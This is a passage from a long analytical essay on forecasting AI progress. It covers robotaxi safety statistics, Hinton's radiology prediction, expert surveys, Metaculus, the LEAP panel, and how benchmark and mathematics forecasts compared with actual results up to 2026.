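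The standard of reliability is also very high, because human drivers are safer than they seem. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove that it killed people no more often than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident of matching human drivers, a company with no deaths needs to go so far that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same:

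e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.0/r = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. Waymo had nearly reached this distance by June 2026, but by the end of 2025 at least two people had died in crashes where another driver ran into one of its cars. If the test counts deaths regardless of fault, two deaths raise the required distance to about 580 million miles. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. A major software change also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because the new software may drive differently.

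Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so Waymo can use them to compare its cars with human drivers sooner. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes by June 2026, but they had about 180. Showing this clear difference in such detail took hundreds of millions of miles on the road, so regulators had to allow services before anyone could prove that they were safer in fatal crashes.

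Liability made companies more cautious. A human driver or an insurer usually pays for that driver's mistakes, but a company whose software does the driving is responsible for every car at once. Cruise showed that one badly handled crash could end the business. Tesla avoided much of this risk for years by selling a system that owners had to supervise, as they still did in December 2026.

Expansion was also slow because it had to happen city by city. In each city, Waymo maps the streets, tests its cars on them and obtains any permits the local authorities require. It then needs vehicles, depots and staff there before it collects many fares. Hubbard reports that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger on board. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in that quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. The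 division also includes other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's, but a service that works can remain expensive for a long time.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Radiology shows a different gap, between doing a task and doing a job. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

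Programs matched or beat radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding particular abnormalities in a scan, and by 2025 the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Employment of radiologists still rose. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and many had vacancies they could not fill.

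Hinton had treated a radiologist's job as only reading images. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result. Most of the products detected one condition or a few, whereas a radiologist has to notice any abnormality on the scan. Faster reading can also increase the demand for scans. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

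Hinton's advice to close the training programmes was riskier than his forecast. A doctor who began the usual five years of specialist training in 2016 finished in 2021, during a shortage. If hospitals had followed his advice, they could not have replaced those doctors quickly once the forecast failed. Even a 50 percent chance that the forecast was right would have been a poor reason to close the programmes.

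### What the sceptics' mistakes say about AGI

People who expect AGI soon often cite this history to argue that today's sceptics about AGI are wrong too. Experts doubted that machines could beat the champions at chess and Go or drive through a city, and machines now do all three.

Cars are an awkward example for this argument, because whether the sceptics were wrong depends on what they doubted. Levy and Murnane were wrong to doubt that a computer could drive, but anyone who doubted in 2016 that Ford would have robotaxis in volume by 2021 was right. Doubting that AGI will arrive by 2030 is more like doubting Ford's forecast, at least in form, because both doubts concern a date.

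The examples are also a biased selection. Suppose sceptics named 20 tasks they thought machines would not do within 25 years, and were right about 15 of them. The five they got wrong would become famous, while hardly anyone would write about the other 15, because nothing happened. A reader who knew only the famous cases would think the sceptics had always been wrong. People also tend to forget the promises that failed. Brin's forecast and the Waymo cars in San Francisco make a good anecdote, but few people now remember Nissan's promise for 2020.

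The bias can also run the other way, since critics of AI tend to collect Simon's forecast of 1965, Musk's million robotaxis and Hinton's advice, and leave out the pessimistic forecasts of Hofstadter and of Levy and Murnane. A forecast that something will never happen is also at a disadvantage in any such collection, because a single success refutes it and no amount of waiting can confirm it.

A fair sample would start with all the public forecasts from some period, chosen before anyone checked how they turned out. It would include forecasts of success and of failure, about tasks machines have mastered and tasks they haven't. Each forecast would need a stated event and date, and someone other than the forecaster should grade it. The sample would also include dull forecasts that were roughly right. In a research brief for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton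 (2020) expected vehicles without safety drivers to take at least a decade to spread over large areas, with the service growing region by region. Their forecast is rarely quoted, but six years later it describes Waymo's expansion well.

Even a fair sample of predictions would contain fewer independent cases than it appeared to. Ford, BMW and GM all made their promises within about eighteen months, after seeing the same demonstrations and each other's announcements, so their failures are closer to one mistake than to three. The predictions would also be about single tasks, while AGI requires the ability to do most or all tasks, so a good forecasting record on driving would be only indirect evidence about forecasts of AGI.

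The record supports some caution about confident predictions, whether of "never" or of a near date. A forecaster who says "never" has to rule out methods that nobody has invented yet. Levy and Murnane had a good argument against writing rules for driving, but it did not apply to a car that learned from examples. Predicting a near date with confidence requires knowing that the remaining problems are small, and the rare problems that take longest to solve don't show up in a demonstration. When Musk predicted two years in 2015 and Ford predicted five in 2016, both assumed that most of the work was done.

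How much of this delay would apply to AGI depends on the kind of work it does. A car's mistake can kill someone before anyone can correct it, so companies had to reach very high reliability before they could sell driverless rides. A program that writes software or mathematical proofs can fail often and still be useful, because a person or another program can check its results and discard the bad ones. It also doesn't need a new map or depot in each city. The history of self-driving cars is therefore a reasonable guide to AI in surgery or air traffic control, but the delay would probably be shorter for AI that does research on a laboratory's own computers.

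## 2012 to 2026: what surveys, expert panels and prediction markets say about AGI dates

Another way to put a date on AGI is to ask many people and combine their answers. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, almost all of whom thought machines of adult human intelligence were at least 20 years away. Since 2012 researchers have run larger surveys, while a standing panel and several public websites have let forecasters revise their dates as AI improves. The latest median dates run from about 2033 to 2116, and differences in how the questions are worded account for much of that range.

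### Surveys from 2012 to 2019

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers from 170 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013. They were asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a fairly low threshold for AGI, since the machine need only match a typical human, and only in most professions. The median estimate for a 50 percent chance fell between 2040 and 2050, and the median for a 90 percent chance was 2075.

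They also asked how soon superintelligence would follow. The median answer was a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Most respondents therefore agreed with Good and Chalmers that much more capable machines would follow human-level ones, but doubted that they would arrive suddenly.

The choice of respondents was a weakness. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, while 72 came from a conference on AGI and might be expected to think it near. The effect was modest, with a median of 2040 for the conference group and 2050 for the leading experts. A larger survey in the same paper found medians in the 2060s among AI and robotics experts and around 2040 among the public.

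In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to test whether experts shared Bostrom's concerns. Of the 80 who replied, about two-thirds thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away and a quarter thought it would never arrive. The two polls hardly conflict, although Etzioni presented his as a rebuttal, because someone who expected human-level machines in 2045 and superintelligence up to thirty years later would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

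For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues took a more systematic approach, inviting everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 responded. The survey also set a much higher threshold, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2061. Researchers from Asia expected it in 30 years and those from North America in 74. They had all published at the same conferences, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap.

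Other surveys show how much forecasts depend on the capability threshold. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could automate 90 percent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99 percent of them within 50 years. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with more confidence, than attendees of the two general conferences.

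A survey in late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median date of 2060 for machines able to do every or almost every task that people can do. It also included some of the researchers surveyed in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few took part that the change was not statistically significant.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

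Grace's team repeated its survey with almost the same questions in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered authors from the two original conferences, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers from six publication venues.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, after barely moving between 2016 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 survey and the next one, which is the obvious explanation, although recruiting researchers from more publication venues may have contributed. The date for a 10 percent chance moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027. Researchers had mostly raised their estimates of the chances for the 2030s and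 2040s, and had changed their estimates for the next few years much less.

In each survey, some respondents received a question about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible rather than whether anyone would adopt it.

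| Year of survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Labour should therefore be fully automatable by the time machines can do every task, yet respondents put full automation about 70 to 100 years later. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the two groups holding different views about AI.

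The order of the questions may be part of the reason. People who received the occupation question first had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name the last job machines would take over. This draws attention to the hardest cases, whereas it is easy to imagine one very capable machine doing "every task". "Full automation of labor" also sounds like a change in the economy, despite the instruction about feasibility. Nobody has established which explanation is right, or which of the two dates better reflects what researchers believe.

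The mistake is easy to make even when comparing the surveys. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues describes the task question from Grace's survey in Müller and Bostrom's words, as being about a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That wording would make a gap of 69 years unsurprising, because "most professions" is a far lower threshold than all of them. But Grace's team compared "every task" with every occupation.

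The format of the question also affects the dates people give. Grace's team asked some respondents for the probability of AGI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked others for the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The answers from the first group generally implied later dates. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

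The team combined the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. If one researcher gives AGI a 90 percent chance by 2047 and another gives it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, so 2047 becomes the group's median date even though neither researcher thinks the chance is 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that choosing the curve and the averaging method both require judgment. His reanalysis, which also pools the task and occupation questions, puts the median in the 2070s.

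Grace led a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that its results were "coming soon", and in early 2026 the RAND review still relied on the 2023 figures. An annual survey that takes more than a year to publish is a poor way to follow opinion when new models appear every few weeks.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Forecasting websites react much faster. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a spread of probabilities over dates and change it at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into a community prediction. Forecasters earn points under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One such rule gives ln q points if an event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, where q is the probability the forecaster reported. If the forecaster really believes the probability is p, the expected score is

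p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects a score of −0.61 from saying so, but −0.93 from exaggerating to 95 percent.

A prediction market instead estimates probabilities through trading. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40 percent. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher expects to profit, on average, by buying, which pushes the price up.

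According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's main AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions from a large set of academic and professional subjects, solve programming problems of the kind employers use in job interviews, and assemble a detailed model car from its instructions.

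A system could transform the economy and still fail this test, since most office work does not involve model cars, or pass all four parts without being able to run a hospital or a building site. Sarma and colleagues consider the threshold lower than many definitions of AGI, and think the need for checkable criteria probably makes the dates on forecasting sites earlier than those in surveys. The 14-year gap between Metaculus's 2033 and the AI researchers' 2047 is therefore between forecasts of different events, made more than two years apart.

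### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mainly on questions about world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026.

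The Institute defined AGI as an AI system on commercial sale that satisfies two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition excludes manual work, which Grace's questions include, but it requires much better than typical performance and excludes any system that a company keeps for its own use. A footnote in the same post sets a higher standard than the 90th percentile, defining the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

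The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance of no AGI this century. Including that chance gives an overall probability of AGI of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between the last two dates, it reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This conversion is rough, because medians of many people's answers need not combine like one person's forecast, but the date by which AGI is as likely as not is clearly later than 2050.

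The LEAP panelists were also forecasting an opinion, because the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That gives the question a definite way to resolve, but experts may take years to agree that a system meets the definition, even if it already does. They may also raise their standards each time AI succeeds at something, as people did with chess.

The Institute had already misreported answers to this kind of question. In an earlier wave, it described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each one as the best match. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose "rapid progress", and the Institute's first report wrongly presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that 23 of every 100 panelists will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that it will be the most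 popular choice. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement on a web forum, discussed the mistake, and the Institute corrected both the report and the post.

### Is AGI always about 20 years away?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever year it was made. Experts showed the same tendency as everyone else. A date about 20 years away is near enough to attract interest but far enough off that the forecaster is unlikely to be embarrassed soon.

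Armstrong and Sotala used whatever predictions people had found, so their collection probably overrepresents bold and famous ones. Many predictions were vague, and the researchers had to choose the single year that best represented each. Most of the 95 predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year range.

It can also be reasonable to keep predicting AGI the same number of years away. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4 percent chance of happening each year, regardless of how long people have already waited. The chance that it happens within 20 years is then always about 50 percent, so a rational forecaster would give a median date 20 years away every year until the discovery happened. The pattern Armstrong and Sotala found is suspicious only when forecasters say they are measuring steady progress towards a known goal, because the remaining time should then shrink.

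Since 2016 the distance has shrunk:

| Forecast | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | 2040 to 2050 | 27 to 38 |
| AI researchers, 2016, every task | 2061 | 45 |
| Metaculus, 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| AI researchers, 2022, every task | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023, every task | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | About 2033 | 7 |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

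The forecasts from the 2023 researchers and the LEAP experts now fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range, so habit could still be influencing them. Habit cannot easily explain the change in the Metaculus date, which moved from far beyond the range to well short of it in six years.

### Why nobody can score these dates yet

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and no AGI forecast has yet come true. The only dates that have clearly failed are the ones that have passed, such as Simon's 1985. Anyone who judged forecasters by these alone would conclude that they always predict AGI too early, but a date that is too late can't be shown to be wrong until AGI arrives.

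Many forecasts would be hard to score even then. In 2018, respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought AI could already automate 21.5 percent of human tasks, and they expected 40 percent by 2023. No statistical office measures the share of tasks that machines could feasibly do, so nobody can say whether they were right. Grace's definition would also be hard to check, because someone would have to show that machines could do "every task" more cheaply than people, including tasks that no one has tried to automate.

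Surveys also have low response rates. About 21 percent of invited researchers answered in 2016 and about 15 percent in 2023. If those who think AGI is near are more willing to answer, the resulting dates will be too early. Grace's team tried to prevent this in 2023 by paying respondents and revealing little about the subject in advance. These steps help reduce bias in who replies, but the people who become AI researchers may already be more optimistic about the field than other scientists.

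Respondents gain nothing by being right, and AI researchers have had little practice at forecasting. Metaculus rewards accuracy, but points that arrive in 2050 are a weak incentive today. Money does not solve the problem because it is tied up until a contract pays out. Suppose a contract will pay $1 at the end of 2050, and savings earn 4 percent a year. At the end of 2026 that dollar is worth

1/1.04²⁴ ≈ $0.39,

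so even a trader who was certain of winning should not pay more than 39 cents. Read as a probability, the price would be 61 percentage points too low. An exchange can reduce this error by paying interest on deposits, but few people want to commit money for that long, and in a market with few traders one rich participant can move the price. Sarma and colleagues note that people with stakes in AI companies may have a reason to do so, since a nearer date for AGI can attract investment.

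### Whether short-range skill carries over to decades

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. They could update often and learned quickly from their mistakes. They have neither advantage when forecasting AGI for 2050.

There is little good evidence on how accurate forecasts are over decades. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the subject for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that few old long-range forecasts were precise enough to score. In 2023 Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified the superforecasters, and his colleagues published a rare test of such forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Forecasters can therefore have some skill decades ahead, at least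 for slow processes with many comparable past cases, but AGI has no past cases.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters made forecasts about AI. They exchanged arguments with specialists for months, but the groups still disagreed substantially at the end. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound change. It notes that nobody has tested superforecasters over such a long period.

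Even these skilled forecasters were sensitive to wording. In the same tournament, they gave a 21 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists by 2050, and a 75 percent chance by 2100. The two views are compatible, since Bostrom might accept a system that could not replace all human labour. But a reader who saw only the 13 percent would get a very different impression of what superforecasters thought from one who saw only the 75 percent.

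Their views also changed quickly. By spring 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave about a 40 percent chance that people would generally agree AGI exists by 2047, roughly twice the chance the earlier group had given that Bostrom would agree it exists by 2050. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had. Their good record in forecasting world politics did not give them an advantage on AI even over a short period, which is a reason to give their AGI dates no more weight than those of specialists.

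### Do the methods agree independently?

Sarma and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that the direction of change is still informative. Expert surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power, such as Cotra's, have all moved towards earlier dates. Each method has different weaknesses, so if the methods were independent, they would be unlikely to all err in the same direction.

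These forecasts are only partly independent. Researchers, Metaculus users and superforecasters all saw ChatGPT at the same time, read the same test results and could read each other's forecasts. They also use the same measurements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task AI can complete, and the LEAP panel forecasts that figure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their model originally used the same estimate to predict when AI would automate programming. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is at ordinary work, the panel's and the model's forecasts could both be too early for the same reason. The field is also small. Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose models the RAND review discusses, both gave its writers feedback.

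A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three methods have errors of equal size and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Averaging them is then as good as averaging

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent methods. If ρ is zero, there are three. If ρ is 0.8, there are only about 1.2, so the second and third methods add very little. Nobody can measure ρ for AGI dates until AGI arrives and the errors become known, but with so many shared sources it is probably well above zero.

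Some of the evidence is more independent than this. The forecast from Cotra's model changed mainly because analysts corrected its growth rates for algorithms and spending, which do not depend on how impressive a chatbot seems. Changes in who took part also cannot be the only explanation, because the average ratings in LEAP rose slightly among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The panel rates AI's expected impact in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

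Agreement about direction also doesn't settle the date. Forecasters who expected to move their dates earlier next year would have reason to do so now, so years of movement in one direction suggest that AI progress repeatedly surprised them or that they reacted too slowly. Either way, the dates they gave in 2020 look too late judged by their later forecasts, but their current dates could be too late or too early.

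## 2021 to 2026: forecasts of AI test scores and mathematics, compared with results

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI yet, but since 2021 forecasters have also predicted nearer events, such as the best score AI would reach on a given test by a given date. Many of those dates have passed. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do, and their largest errors were in mathematics.

### Test scores and the Mathematical Olympiad

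In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the website Hypermind for four benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best program at the time solved about 7 percent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 percent by June 2022, about three years ahead of the forecast.

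Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, also rose faster than the forecasters expected. Only scores on a robustness benchmark, which tests how well programs cope with misleading inputs, rose more slowly than expected.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, when the best MATH score was 69.6 percent. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. He ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd first, followed by the AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then the tournament's superforecasters, and then Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts alongside the others, and he had only two results to go on.

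The tournament's own results support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' 2022 predictions with what happened. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the best school students write proofs.

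| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four.

Across all 38 tournament questions that had resolved, on subjects from nuclear weapons to energy, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less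 accurate about hydrogen.

### Were the experts of 2016 right?

AI researchers seemed to have done much better in the 2016 round of Katja Grace's survey, in which they gave dates for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander scored their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that they had dated six milestones too early and six too late, which he called "just right". They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that date exactly right. The only result outside their 90 percent range was that AI still could not beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

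By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones in the 2022 survey, all earlier than the researchers had predicted and eight outside the 90 percent range. Some predictions were already too late when the researchers made them. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median prediction for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

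Alexander suspected that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current date is. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date moved three years later, half the time that had passed. If respondents always answer about six years for a task that seems "hard but not impossible", their forecasts can look much more accurate in one survey than in the next, even though their method hasn't changed.

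His verdict on the 2016 forecasts also covers only milestones that AI had reached by 2023 or that were overdue by then. It therefore leaves out the researchers' forecast that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. AI did so in 2026, forty years early.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Two later reviews cover the period since the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd scored forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 and was one of the forecasters. He published an essay in March 2025 on the case for AGI by 2030 and joined the LEAP panel that August. His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI fits that essay's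 argument, but he also marks down his own forecasts.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | AI Digest survey | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | AI Digest survey | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | AI Digest survey | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | AI Digest survey | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
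| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest survey | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both of his benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. Experts in another Forecasting Research Institute study expected even less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 55 percent by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

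The revenue figures are annualised, which means they extend the current rate of sales to a full year. The survey's respondents started from an outdated figure for OpenAI, but that explains only part of their underestimate. The three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Todd may have overestimated revenue for 2026, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year.

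### Which forecasters did best

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, rates the leaders' forecasts less favourably than Todd does. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The four it marked wrong were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and three forecasts for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon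 Musk expected AI smarter than any human. The two assessments are compatible, because the website marks any forecast that misses its date as wrong, while Todd gives credit for coming close. Five famous predictions are also too few to rank the forecasters.

A bigger problem with all these rankings is that they cover a period when AI kept improving faster than expected. In such a period, forecasters who tend to predict fast progress rank higher, whether or not they understand the subject better. Todd's rule of thumb would have failed badly if applied to company leaders' promises about self-driving cars.

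Forecasters of every kind also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have fallen inside more than half of them.

### Why percentages mislead

One reason Todd gives for his errors is that benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as AI improves. Scores rise slowly while almost every question is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest questions remain.

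If a program answers a share s of questions correctly, its odds of a correct answer are s/(1 − s), which is 1 at a score of 50 percent and 9 at 90 percent. On the standard S-curve, called the logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor in every equal period. When s is small, the odds are almost the same as s, so the score itself doubles at regular intervals. A rise from 2 to 4 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.04, is therefore about the same step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, which multiplies them by 2.25. Todd had been inclined to treat a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to one from 10 to 12 percent.

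The next table starts at 2 percent and doubles the odds at every step. The last column shows what someone would predict by adding the first step's gain of 1.9 points each time.

| Step | Score on the S-curve | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 72% | 15% |
| 10 | 95% | 21% |

However, this mistake does not explain the largest misses. On MATH, the Hypermind forecasts of 12.7 percent for 2022 and 52 percent for 2025 both imply that the odds would double about once a year, so the forecasters had allowed for the S-curve. The odds actually doubled almost four times in the first year. Todd's FrontierMath forecasts also follow an S-curve, with the odds doubling about one and a half times a year between 2026 and 2030. In the first nine months of 2026, the odds doubled four and a half times, about four times the forecast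 rate.

The rate was not steady either. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, which doubled the odds nearly four times. All of 2025 added little more than one more doubling. Using odds corrects the arithmetic of a forecast, but the forecaster still has to guess when the next jump will come. Once the score is near the top, the benchmark also stops measuring progress, because a much better program can gain only a few points.

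### Forecasts of famous proofs

The forecasts for mathematics were even less accurate than those for test scores. In December 2024 Grace's survey included a question about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd reports that the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

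In June 2025 the institute's president said AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about those problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040 at 60 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance at around 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. Todd put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the rapid progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

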